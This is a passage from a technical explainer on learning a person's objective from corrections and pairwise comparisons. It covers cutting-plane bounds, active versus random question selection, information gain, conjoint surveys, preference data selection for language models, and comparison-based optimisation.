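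Xie and colleagues assume that a range of weights, rather than a single true set, would satisfy the person. They also assume that this range contains a ball of radius ρ, and that every correction is right for all the weights in the ball. No cut can then remove any part of the ball, so the candidate set always contains it. Each correction shrinks the set by at least a fixed proportion, so the corrections must stop before the set would become smaller than the ball. They stop only when the robot's guess is acceptable.

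This assumption rules out the manager who comments only on length. Suppose any weights within 0.05 of the true ones are acceptable. Once t1 is known precisely enough, another comment about length would exclude some acceptable weights, so the manager has to comment on tone or accept the report. The guarantee is sound, but its assumption is harder for people to satisfy than the original one, which required each correction to be right only for the true weights.

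The method can also detect when the starting box is too small. If all the acceptable weights lie outside the box, the candidate set shrinks towards the box's edge. In one test the true weights were 0.6 and 1, but the box allowed values only up to 0.8. The guesses moved to the edge, and the program stopped after seven corrections. The theorem assumes that acceptable weights exist outside the box, so it doesn't cover a constraint that depends on a feature the robot lacks. A true weight close to the edge could cause a false alarm.

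In simulations of a pendulum with two unknown weights, the method needed 11.8 corrections on average, compared with 240 for a method that treated each correction as an exact measurement of the slope. In this small problem, choosing a random point from the candidate set worked almost as well as choosing the centre, averaging 11.9 corrections, but the number varied more from run to run.

Fifteen students then taught robots in two simulated games and one physical task.

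| Task | Successful trials | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Moving a robot arm through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring water from a moving robot arm | 84.0% | 6.88 |

These studies had no comparison method, so they show that people can teach a constraint this way but not that it is the best way. The main cause of failures was wrong corrections, which can permanently remove the acceptable weights.

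The drone game also shows how an untested part of an objective can go unnoticed. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone was always climbing and people mostly corrected it near the top edge. The constraint it learned matched the gate's top edge but not its bottom edge. Xie and colleagues expect that the drone would fail if given a target below the gate. In the game, the constraint worked well enough that people counted most trials as successes.

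### When the learner does not know the plane

So far, the number of answers needed has grown roughly in proportion to the number of weights. In the problem that Basu and colleagues study, it grows at least with the square of the number of dimensions. The learner searches for a hidden convex region but cannot see the planes that separate its guesses from the region. The region lies inside a box that extends from −R to R in each of d dimensions, and it contains a smaller box that extends ρ either side of its centre.

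Basu and colleagues consider two types of question. In the first, the learner asks for one binary digit of one of the d numbers that describe the plane's tilt. Finding a point in the region then takes a number of questions of at least the order of

d² log(R/ρ)

In the second, the learner names a direction and asks whether the plane faces that way. The bound is then slightly lower, on the order of d² (1 + log(R/ρ) / log d). Learners can nearly match both bounds by asking enough questions to estimate each plane's tilt and then using an ordinary cutting-plane method.

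The proof for the second type imagines an opponent who gives the least helpful answers possible. Suppose the learner asks d/2 questions, each about one point and one direction. Some plane contains all the points and runs parallel to all the directions, because this places at most d − 1 conditions on its tilt. The opponent can therefore answer every question as if that plane were the boundary, so the learner gets only one cut from d/2 questions. The opponent then does the same with a second plane at right angles to the first, and so on. After about d²/8 questions, the region could still be anywhere in a box about 1/(3d) as wide as the original, and the opponent repeats the process inside it.

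The result describes how fast the number of questions grows, but the number itself can be small. For ten dimensions, d²/8 is 12.5, which is less than the counting bound for any reasonable accuracy.

This is consistent with the earlier results because the unknowns are different. When the manager compares two reports, the assistant already knows where the plane lies and needs only one bit to learn which side the true weights are on. Basu and colleagues' learner has to work out the plane's tilt, so each cut takes about d questions, and the learner needs about d cuts to shrink the region by a constant factor in every dimension.

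A directional correction also gives a complete cut, because the robot can calculate the plane from the push itself. If the robot had no list of features and could only ask whether a small change to its controls would help, it could not calculate the plane, and each answer would give it one fact about an unknown slope. Basu and colleagues expect a similar d² bound to apply to minimising an unknown function, but they have proved it only for finding a point in a hidden region.

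## Choosing which comparisons to ask

A directional correction splits the possible objectives at the learner's current guess, because the person is reacting to that guess. To get a similar split from comparisons, the learner has to choose pairs whose answers it can't yet predict. How many comparisons this saves over showing people random pairs depends on how precisely we need to know the objective and how often people answer wrongly.

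### Halving a range and sampling it at random

Suppose t1, the weight for brevity, is the only unknown, and the assistant is trying to narrow it to a range of width e. As before, it can offer a unit of brevity in exchange for some amount of accuracy. If each answer halves the remaining range, the assistant needs log2(1/e) answers, rounded up, which is 10 for e = 1/1000.

Suppose the assistant asks about N amounts chosen at random between 0 and 1. The nearest amount on each side of t1 is about 1/N away on average, so the remaining range is about 2/N wide. Reducing it to 1/1000 takes about 2,000 answers. A fixed list of evenly spaced amounts still needs 999.

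| Width of the final range | Halving | Evenly spaced list | Random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 4 | 9 | About 20 |
| 1/100 | 7 | 99 | About 200 |
| 1/1000 | 10 | 999 | About 2,000 |

Random questions become less useful as the assistant learns. Once it has narrowed t1 to a range of width 1/100, only one random question in 100 falls inside that range, and the assistant can already predict the answers to the other 99. For a rough estimate, though, choosing the questions instead of asking them at random saves only a few answers.

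### The same gap with many weights

With several weights, we can treat each comparison as a point whose coordinates are the differences between the two reports' features. The weights define a plane through the origin, and the manager's answer shows which side of the plane the point is on. Learning the weights is therefore the standard machine learning problem of finding a linear boundary from labelled points.

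Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, compare a learner that receives labels for random points with one that chooses which points to have labelled. Each wants to predict all but a fraction e of future labels correctly. With d weights, the number of labels grows in proportion to

random points: d/e

chosen points: d log(1/e)

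For 10 weights and e = 1/1000, this is about 10,000 labels with random points and 100 with chosen points, ignoring constant factors. Balcan and Long prove that no method can improve on d/e with random points. Their own method queries only points in a band around its current estimate of the boundary, and narrows the band as the estimate improves. This works because when two boundaries are at a small angle to each other, almost all the points they classify differently lie close to them.

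The result requires the boundary to pass through the origin, which it always does for comparisons because two identical reports have the same value. It also requires correct labels, although Balcan and Long extend it to some kinds of noise. The points must also come from a log-concave distribution, a class that includes the bell curve and the uniform distribution over any convex region. If the two reports in each pair are drawn independently from log-concave distributions, their difference also has a log-concave distribution.

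Engineers have the same problem when a sensor records only whether a measurement is positive or negative. Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals*, study how to recover a list of n numbers from m such one-bit measurements when only s of the numbers are not zero. They express the amount of data as

λ = m / (s log(n/s))

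If a manager might care about any of 1,000 features but cares about only 10, then s log(n/s) is about 46, so 460 answers give a λ of about 10.

With fixed questions, the error can't fall faster than about 1/λ, even if the learner knows in advance which features matter. If the learner adapts the questions to earlier answers, the error can fall exponentially with λ. Doubling the number of answers then roughly squares the error, for example reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01, while with fixed questions it would at best fall to about 0.05.

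Only part of each question has to depend on earlier answers. In Baraniuk and colleagues' method, the learner measures in random directions and adjusts the thresholds after each batch of answers. The assistant could do this by offering random bundles of changes in brevity and tone, and asking for as much accuracy in return as it currently thinks each bundle is worth. If the measurements are noisy, the learner's error shrinks exponentially only until it is about as large as the noise.

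### When choosing does not help

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) gives an example in which even the best questions are little better than random ones. The points lie on a circle, and a straight line separates the positive ones from the negative ones. Suppose each point is a report, and the manager approves every report except those in one slice, a thousandth of the circle. The slice could be in any of 1,000 places. Each approval rules out only one of them, so the assistant needs about 500 answers for a 50% chance of finding the slice.

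The assumption that the boundary passes through the origin, here the centre of the circle, fails because an approval depends on an unknown threshold. A line through the centre would put half of the reports on each side, but a line set by an unknown threshold can cut off any slice, however small.

The difficulty ends once the assistant finds one rejected report, because it can then locate both edges of the slice by halving. If the manager rejects 10% of reports, the assistant needs about 10 random questions on average to find a rejected one. It then needs about 20 more questions to locate both edges to within a thousandth of the circle. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman (2008) therefore warn that lower bounds like Dasgupta's need careful interpretation. They prove that choosing questions still reduces the number needed in the limit of high accuracy, often exponentially.

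Comparisons avoid the long search because the threshold doesn't affect them. The assistant can use them to find the worst report on the circle by repeatedly halving the section it searches. If the manager rejects anything, they reject that report, so the assistant needs only one approval question before it starts looking for the edges of the rejected region. Dasgupta gets the same effect by adding a few unusual points whose labels don't depend on the threshold, but a learner that can't construct such points may need a very large pool to find them.

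### Combining approvals with comparisons

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, turn this combination into a general method. Suppose a manager has n reports, each with two features, and the assistant wants to know which ones the manager would approve. It works in rounds:

1. Pick 30 reports at random and ask whether the manager approves each one.
2. Use comparisons to find the worst approved report and the best rejected one.
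3. Work out which other reports must be on the same side of the threshold as each of these.
4. Repeat with the reports that are still undecided.

The third step uses the linear form of the objective. Let q be the worst approved report in the sample, and let p and r be two others that the manager approved. Suppose an undecided report's features equal those of q, plus a times the difference between p and q, plus b times the difference between r and q, where a and b are not negative. Its value is then

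V(q) + a (V(p) − V(q)) + b (V(r) − V(q))

Both brackets are at least zero, so the report is at least as good as q and the manager would approve it. Reversing the argument identifies reports that the manager would reject.

A round takes at most 60 answers and has at least an even chance of settling half of the undecided reports. For a million reports, the assistant therefore needs at most about 2,400 answers on average. With approvals alone, it would need an answer for nearly every report in the worst case.

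The guarantee fails with three or more features. Kane and colleagues construct sets of points that many boundaries would put in the same order, so comparisons don't help identify the right one. The number of answers needed can then grow in proportion to n again. It returns to roughly d log(1/g) log n if every point is at least a distance g from the boundary, with the points scaled to lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) instead makes weak assumptions about how the points are distributed, and proves that comparisons restore fast rates in higher dimensions.

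### Volume removal

A robot that asks someone to compare two motions needs a rule for choosing them. Sadigh and colleagues choose the pair whose answer should remove the most volume from the set of possible weights. Because people make mistakes, their method doesn't discard any weights outright, but lowers the probability of those that make the person's answer unlikely. In a simulated driving task, it learned faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate their own pairs.

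Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this rule. Let p be the probability that a person with a particular set of weights chooses the first option, and let P be the average of p over all the weights still in play. The expected volume removed is then

1 − P² − (1 − P)²

This is largest, at 0.5, when P is 0.5. It depends only on the average, so it gives the same maximum score to two very different questions. In one, half of the possible weights make the first option the certain choice and the other half make the second option certain, so the answer would rule out half the weights. In the other, the two options are identical and everyone chooses at random, so the answer would reveal nothing.

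A comparison between near-identical options can also score highly. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot that knows only that someone's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. To split the range evenly, it asks whether they would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. A person with perfect judgement could answer, but a real person can hardly tell the difference.

They point out that volume removal has worked in practice because the software usually doesn't find the best-scoring question. The optimisation problem has many local peaks, and the software tends to stop at one where the two options can be told apart.

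### Information gain

The remedy is to subtract the person's own uncertainty. If someone chooses an option with probability p, the uncertainty in their answer, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

This is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The information a question is expected to provide is

H(P) − average of H(p)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's. The best question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can easily give.

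Suppose t1 could be anything from 0 to 1, and the manager's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model. The questions below all have their boundary at t1 = 0.5 but differ in the size of the trade.

| Choice offered | Expected volume removed | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical reports | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 1 unit of brevity or 0.5 units of accuracy | 0.5 | 0.015 bits |
| 10 units of brevity or 5 units of accuracy | 0.5 | 0.54 bits |

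The large trade provides more than 35 times as much information as the small one. If t1 is 0.6, the small trade changes the report's value by 0.1, and the manager answers correctly 52% of the time. The large trade changes it by 1, and the manager answers correctly 73% of the time. If the manager always answered correctly, the two questions would be equally good.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly generated objectives for each. Information gain learned faster in all four, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially the early ones. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal, but it still did worse than information gain. Random questions produced only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did, so the extra errors are largely specific to volume removal.

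Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks, and 12 in a task with a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those answers.

A robot can use the same measure to decide when to stop asking. If each question has a minimum information gain that would justify asking it, the robot should stop once no remaining question is expected to reach its minimum. With a minimum of 0.05 bits, the assistant would offer the large trade in the table but not the small one. Somebody still has to decide how many bits justify taking a minute of the manager's time. The calculations also depend on the model of the person. If the manager finds large trades harder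 to judge than the Bradley–Terry model implies, because the two reports are so different, the assistant will choose the wrong questions.

### Adaptive questionnaires in market research

Market researchers use a similar method to learn how much each feature of a product matters to customers. In choice-based conjoint analysis, people repeatedly choose between products that differ in several features, such as price and picture quality for a camera. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, developed a way to adapt the questions to each person's previous answers. The candidate set is a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and they look for questions that meet four conditions:

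- No product is better than another in every respect.
- Every possible answer is consistent with some of the remaining weights.
- All the answers are about equally likely.
- The remaining set is not long and thin.

The last condition is needed because methods that track only volume can leave one weight almost completely unknown. To meet it, Toubia and colleagues find the centre of the candidate set and its longest axis. They take the weights at each end of that axis, which are very different, and design the product that a person with those weights would like best within a budget. The respondent's choice between the two products then cuts the candidate set roughly in half across that axis.

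The team simulated people answering 16 questions, each with four products. They compared adaptive questions with random ones and with a fixed, balanced questionnaire. The table shows the error in the estimated weights relative to their average size. Each person's estimates also used the other people's answers.

| Simulated people | Random questions | Fixed questionnaire | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
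| Accurate, with similar tastes | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.418 |
| Accurate, with varied tastes | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.570 |
| Error-prone, with similar tastes | 1.027 | 0.964 | 1.033 |
| Error-prone, with varied tastes | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.928 |

Adaptive questions gave the lowest error when people answered accurately, but it was only 4–6% lower than with random questions. The advantage grew to about a third when the estimates used only the person's own answers. When people made many mistakes, adaptive questions gave the largest error of the three. In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) called the results a "mixed success". They explain that the original method treats every answer as certain, so a mistaken answer affects the questions that follow it. They propose a version that accounts for possible mistakes in the answers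 when it chooses each question.

The original method was practical with real people. In a web survey about the design of a business school's executive programmes, 354 people took part, and 95% of those who started the 12 choice questions finished them. The answers divided the possibilities about as evenly as intended. But the school wanted a single questionnaire, so the survey couldn't show whether adaptive questions were better than random ones.

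### Learning from surprises

Sometimes nobody chooses the questions, and the learner has to do whatever tasks come up. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an agent that performs a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking a car. The person also cares about things that apply to every task, such as being considerate to other drivers, and the agent has to learn how much these matter.

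For each task, the agent proposes the behaviour that would be best if its current guess about the person's weights were right. If this is worse than the best behaviour by more than e, the person is surprised and demonstrates what they would have done. We then know two things:

under the agent's guess: value of demonstration − value of proposal ≤ 0

under the true weights: value of demonstration − value of proposal > e

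The task's own reward contributes equally to both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it. What remains is an inequality that the true weights satisfy and whose boundary passes through the guess. Every surprise therefore provides a central cut. The agent keeps an ellipsoid around the remaining weights and guesses its centre. If all d weights start between −1 and 1, the number of surprises is at most

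2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / e)

For e = 0.1, the limit is 48 with two weights and about 1,065 with ten, no matter how many tasks the agent performs. Amin and colleagues also prove that, with the least helpful sequence of tasks, the number of mistakes any learner makes must grow at least as fast as d log(1/e).

An agent that can design its own tasks needs about log2(1/e) demonstrations to learn every unknown reward to within e, no matter how many rewards there are. In each state, the agent offers the person a choice between staying for a known bonus and leaving for a state worth nothing. The person's choice shows whether the state's unknown reward plus the bonus is above or below zero. One demonstration reveals the choice in every state, so the agent can halve the range of possible values for all the rewards at once. Ten demonstrations determine each reward to within 1/1000.

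A limit on surprises doesn't guarantee that the agent ever learns the whole objective. An agent given the same parking task every day may park perfectly after one demonstration and learn nothing about motorway driving. Its ignorance does no harm until the tasks change. The limit also requires the person to notice every serious mistake and, in most of the analysis, to demonstrate a complete policy. If they show only a single run in a random environment, the agent has to average several demonstrations before each cut, and the limit grows in proportion to 1/e², up to logarithmic factors.

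### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers of language models can generate far more answer pairs than they can label. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a common rule is to choose the pairs where the reward model is least confident about which answer is better. This rule can have the same flaw as volume removal. It may choose two practically identical answers, because the model will be unsure which is better.

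A more careful rule uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. If the reward is a weighted sum of the network's internal features, one comparison provides information about a single weight in proportion to

p (1 − p) × (difference in that feature)²

where p is the probability of choosing the first answer. The first part favours close decisions, and the second favours answers that differ. Two identical answers score zero. With many weights, the information forms a matrix, and the learner chooses a batch of pairs that makes the matrix's determinant as large as possible. This minimises the volume of the region of uncertainty around the estimated weights. Statisticians have long used the same criterion to design experiments, hence the title of *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies it to the last layer of a reward model and reports strong,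 stable results.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) measures uncertainty by adding an ensemble of 100 small networks to a reward model with about nine billion parameters. The model is unsure where the networks' predictions differ, and the method uses this to select which answers people compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a complete pipeline for collecting comparisons this way and reports that it needs less labelled data.

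These methods mostly aim to improve the reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels but leaves open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained with it. The best data may also depend on the model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) finds that a pair that helps one model can harm another. It reports better results from less data when pairs are selected for the specific model, which suggests that developers can't simply reuse a set of well-chosen comparisons across models.

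Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four language models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using online DPO, in which the model generates new answers during training. One group of runs used random pairs, while the other used an active rule that first chose the prompts for which the model's output was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in the model's implied reward. Both groups used the same number of labels, which came from AI judges.

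The active rule did not consistently increase how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. With one strong judge, models trained with and without the rule both won about 50–60% of the time. Choosing the pairs also made each round of training take about 20 times as long.

The active rule did help in one case, when Oh and colleagues trained the model Gemma-2B to be harmless. Some of the runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 percentage points with one judge and 12 with another. With the active rule, accuracy barely changed. The rule made training more stable but did not reduce the number of labels needed.

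Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses are already so informative that random pairs work well. The low accuracy of the labels and of the target may also play a part. Ignoring constants, choosing questions reduces the number of answers needed from 1/e to log2(1/e). That is a factor of about 100 when e is 1/1000, but only about three when e is 1/10. If noise prevents the model from learning people's preferences more precisely than 1/10, a selection rule can't reduce the number of answers by much.

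The experiment tested only one rule, which was unusual because it favoured pairs with a large difference in implied reward. The model can already predict the answers to those comparisons with confidence, whereas choosing by information gain favours comparisons whose answers it can't predict. The extra computing time would also matter less if people supplied the labels.

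## Finding the best option from comparisons alone

A learner that only has to find the best outcome may not need a list of features. Suppose the report-writing assistant doesn't know which features the manager cares about. It has d writing settings, such as length, formality and the number of examples, and it has to find the settings the manager likes most. It can write two reports with different settings and ask the manager which is better.

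Researchers usually state this problem as minimising an unknown function instead of maximising one. The best settings are the point where the function is lowest, and each comparison shows which of two points has the lower value. For now, we assume that every answer is correct.

### Direction without steepness

To move downhill, the assistant needs to know which way the cost slopes. It can compare its current settings with slightly different ones. If the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, a small step changes the cost by

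step × slope, give or take L × step² / 2

If the step doesn't lower the objective, the slope in that direction is at least −L × step / 2. One comparison therefore gives the sign of the slope, unless the slope is close to zero.

In their 2024 note *Comparisons Are All You Need for Optimizing Smooth Functions*, Chenyi Zhang and Tongyang Li used such comparisons to find the direction of steepest change in three stages:

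1. Raise each setting slightly on its own, to learn whether the cost rises or falls.
2. Trade pairs of settings in equal amounts, to find the one with the steepest slope.
3. Trade every other setting against that one in varying amounts, halving the range each time, to find the ratio between their slopes.

The last stage uses the same kind of trades as those between brevity and accuracy, with the steepest setting in place of accuracy. In the version from *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026), 1,189 comparisons are enough to find the direction to within about 6 degrees when there are 100 settings. Another 297 reduce the error to about 0.6 degrees.

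Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, prove that no method can improve on this rate, which is d times the logarithm of the accuracy. They also give a randomised test of whether a proposed direction is right. The test takes 3,516 comparisons for a two-thirds chance of a correct verdict, whatever the value of d, so with 100 settings, finding the direction from scratch would take fewer comparisons.

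Comparisons can't determine how steep the slope is. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) prove this in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* with the objective functions f(z) = z and f(z) = 2z. Both put every pair of points in the same order, so a learner receives the same answers and makes the same estimate in either case. The true slopes are 1 and 2, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. This ambiguity doesn't affect the direction, because doubling the function doubles every slope and leaves their ratios unchanged.

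### Three rates for smooth convex costs

Most results about the number of comparisons assume that the cost is convex, which means that it never curves downward along a straight line. A convex cost has no false bottoms, so a learner that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck. The results use four quantities:

- d is the number of settings.
- L is the limit on how quickly the slope changes.
- R is the greatest possible distance from the starting settings to the best ones.
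- ε is the amount by which the final cost may exceed the lowest cost.

The last three combine into one measure of the accuracy required:

A = LR² / ε

The starting cost can exceed the lowest cost by at most LR²/2, so A = 400 means reducing the largest possible excess by a factor of 200. Doubling every cost doubles both L and ε, so A doesn't depend on the unit of cost, which can't be learned from comparisons.

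The table gives the number of comparisons that three methods need, leaving out factors that grow only with the logarithms of d and A.

| Method | Comparisons | With d = 100 and A = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised descent (Zhang and Li) | dA | 40,000 |
| Cutting planes (Zhang and Li) | d² | 10,000 |
| Normalised subspace method (Richtárik and Mahran) | d√A | 2,000 |

Normalised descent repeatedly finds the downhill direction and takes a step whose length doesn't depend on the steepness. It needs about A steps, and finding each direction takes about d comparisons. The cutting-plane method finds the downhill direction at a central guess and discards everything on the uphill side, where a convex objective can only be higher. As in Basu and colleagues' problem, it needs about d cuts, each taking about d comparisons.

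The omitted factors are large. Richtárik and Mahran give complete formulas for their own method and for a version of the cutting-plane method. With d = 100 and A = 400, these guarantee success within about 23 million comparisons for the new method and 2.4 million for cutting planes. Nearly all of the new method's limit comes from searches whose length hardly depends on d, so it has the better guarantee when there are more settings. With d = 1,000, the limits are about 27 million comparisons for the new method and 261 million for cutting planes.

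These limits cover the worst case, and a real run might need far fewer comparisons. But even the 2,000 in the table would take a person nearly eight hours at the art survey's pace, and 2.4 million would take more than a year without a break.

### How the fastest method works

If a learner knows the slopes exactly, "accelerated" methods can use information from earlier steps to reduce the number of steps from about A to about √A. However, the length of their steps depends on the steepness, which comparisons don't reveal. A common alternative adds a known penalty for distance from the start, which makes the objective easier to minimise. That doesn't work with comparisons either, because doubling the objective changes its balance with the penalty but not the person's answers. Zhang and Li left open whether acceleration is possible with comparisons alone.

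Richtárik and Mahran show that they can, by adapting a method that Arkadi Nemirovski published in 1982. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the downhill direction at the current point and represent it as an arrow of length 1.
2. Search along the arrow's direction for the lowest point.
3. Add the arrow to the memory vector, which is the sum of all the arrows so far.
4. Search the plane that contains the starting point, the point just found and the direction of the memory vector, and move to its lowest point.

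Both searches need only comparisons. The search along a line repeatedly halves a range, and the search over a plane uses the ellipsoid method.

The plane search makes the memory useful. At the lowest point of a plane, the cost has no slope in any direction within it, so the next arrow is at right angles to the memory vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, the memory vector's length after K rounds is √K, whereas K arrows pointing the same way would have a total length of K.

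Let the gap be the amount by which the current cost exceeds the lowest cost. Because the cost is convex, the gap divided by the steepness is at most the distance from the starting point to the best point, measured along that round's arrow direction. Adding this up over all the rounds gives

sum of (gap / steepness) ≤ length of memory vector × R = R√K

The line search also guarantees that

fall in the gap each round ≥ steepness² / (2L)

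The gap can therefore stay large only where the slope is steep, and a steep slope makes the gap fall quickly. Combining the two inequalities gives

gap after K rounds ≤ 2LR² / K²

Reaching a gap of ε then takes √(2A) rounds, or 29 when A is 400. The proof uses the steepness, but the method can be run without knowing it.

With a finite number of comparisons, the learner can only approximate the directions and lowest points, so Richtárik and Mahran allow 10√A rounds, or 200 in this example. The learner has to set this number in advance from L, R and ε, because the method cannot test whether the gap is small enough. Richtárik and Mahran note that an automated research framework called Long Tails produced a similar method at about the same time.

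### What an exact number adds

Suppose the manager could give the exact cost of any report instead of comparing two. The assistant could then calculate the slopes, including their steepness, from small differences in cost and use an ordinary accelerated method. This requires the manager to give about d√A cost values. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* that no method can improve on this rate when A is between 32 and d², which is 10,000 for 100 settings.

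Their bound also applies to comparisons. Each comparison can be made from two exact values of the objective, so any method that uses comparisons can be run with at most twice as many exact values. In this range, therefore, no method using either comparisons or exact values can improve on the rate of Richtárik and Mahran's method by more than logarithmic factors.

This is surprising because a number can contain far more information than a yes or no. But each number describes an unknown function at only one point, so the learner still has to explore about d directions to find which way is down.

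The logarithmic factors still matter to the person answering. In the earlier count for ten weights, it took 67 comparisons to match ten exact ratings, and that difference is also a logarithmic factor. The lower bound shows only how the number of comparisons grows, because its constant is so small that for d = 100 and A = 400 it requires only 0.24 comparisons.

When A exceeds d², the cutting-plane method's rate of d² is the best possible for comparisons. Basu and colleagues expected a bound of this kind for minimising an unknown function, and these results establish one for comparisons of smooth convex cost functions.

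### Preferences with no function behind them

Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, object to assuming that a cost nobody can observe is smooth and convex. Comparisons that fit one cost also fit any increasing transformation of it, and the transformed cost can be non-convex or even discontinuous when the original is convex. For example, if the manager prefers whichever report is closer to an ideal, the cost could be the distance from the ideal, which is convex, or the logarithm of one plus that distance, which isn't.

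They therefore make assumptions only about the preferences. The person must be able to rank any two outcomes consistently. For any given outcome, the set of outcomes at least as good must be convex, meaning that a mixture of any two outcomes in the set is also in the set. The set must also have a smooth boundary, which consists of the outcomes the person finds exactly as good as the given one.

Accuracy has to be measured as a distance, since there is no numerical objective value to measure. Scheinberg and Xiong use the distance from the best outcome to the nearest one that is exactly as good as the learner's. If a report is two pages too long, and the manager likes it exactly as much as one that is a page too short, the distance is one page.

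The learner looks for the direction at right angles to the boundary, rather than for a slope. In each of d − 1 planes, it repeatedly halves an angle until it finds a direction that runs along the boundary. Only one line is at right angles to all of these directions, and a final comparison shows which way along it is worse. With 100 settings, finding the direction to within 0.6 degrees takes at most 1,585 comparisons, slightly more than the method based on Zhang and Li's. But the two outcomes can be about 100 times further apart, ignoring constants, which should make them easier for a person to distinguish.

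The learner must also choose a suitable distance between the outcomes without knowing how sharply the boundary curves. If steps in opposite directions both make the outcome worse, the step was too long, so the learner halves it and tries again. This roughly doubles the number of comparisons when there are many settings.

Repeatedly moving in the better direction takes about

dD² / δ²

comparisons, where D is the distance from the starting point to the best outcome and δ is the gap allowed. This requires a further condition that limits how sharply the boundary can curve. If a smooth cost does exist, a gap of δ means that the cost is within Lδ²/2 of the lowest, and the formula becomes roughly dA, the same as for normalised descent.

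Scheinberg and Xiong prove that methods of this type need at least about D²/δ² directions. Richtárik and Mahran's faster rate doesn't contradict this, because they assume a smooth convex objective and measure the gap in objective value instead of distance.

### Choosing the best set

Many choices don't involve adjustable settings. Suppose the assistant must decide which of 30 possible sections to include. There are more than a billion combinations, and a knockout tournament would take about as many comparisons. Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, prove that about n² comparisons are enough for n items, or 900 in this case, again leaving out logarithmic factors. The result holds whatever the rules about which combinations are permitted, even though the learner can compare only permitted ones.

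The result assumes that the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its items, so one answer can settle many other comparisons. If the manager prefers a summary with a methods section to a summary with an appendix, the methods section is worth more than the appendix, so a budget with a methods section is also better than a budget with an appendix.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues adapt the procedure that Kane and colleagues used for approvals. The learner picks a random sample of permitted combinations and sorts it using comparisons. It then discards every combination that, given this order, can't beat the best one in the sample. On average, each round removes at least half of the remaining combinations.

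Few comparisons are needed, but working out what to ask and what to discard can take exponential time. For example, if the rules forbid certain pairs of sections because they overlap, finding the most valuable permitted combination is a notoriously hard computational problem, even when every section's value is known.

Their second approach runs in a reasonable time for some problems, such as assigning workers to jobs when every worker can do every job. The learner guesses the values and works out which combination would be best if the guess were right. It also draws up a short list of comparisons that would prove this combination best if they all came out as predicted. If they do, the learner stops. If one doesn't, the answer shrinks the candidate set and the learner guesses again, much as Jin and colleagues' robot does after a correction.

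### Finding the best choice while the objective stays unknown

Cohen-Addad and colleagues also give examples where comparisons can identify the best choice but not the objective. One has four points joined by weighted links. We can think of the points as four teams in a company, and each weight as the cost of putting two teams in different offices.

| Pair of teams | Cost of separating them, case 1 | Cost of separating them, case 2 |
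|---|---|---|
| Design and engineering | 1,000.01 | 999.99 |
| Design and sales | 999.99 | 1,000.01 |
| Engineering and sales | 100 | 100 |
| Engineering and legal | 50 | 50 |
| Design and legal | 10 | 10 |
| Sales and legal | 1 | 1 |

The company wants the cheapest way to split the teams between two offices, and it can only ask which of two splits is cheaper. There are seven possible splits.

| Teams in one office, with the rest in the other | Total cost, case 1 | Total cost, case 2 |
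|---|---|---|
| Legal | 61 | 61 |
| Sales | 1,100.99 | 1,101.01 |
| Design and sales | 1,111.01 | 1,110.99 |
| Engineering | 1,150.01 | 1,149.99 |
| Design and engineering | 1,159.99 | 1,160.01 |
| Design | 2,010 | 2,010 |
| Design and legal | 2,051 | 2,051 |

The order is the same in both cases. Comparisons show that the company should move the legal team, but they can never show whether design works more closely with engineering or with sales.

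That matters only when the company has to make another decision. Suppose the legal team has moved, and the company now has to divide the other three teams. The cheapest choice is to move sales in case 1 and engineering in case 2, at a cost of 1,099.99 either way. The comparisons that settled the first decision don't show which of these teams to move.

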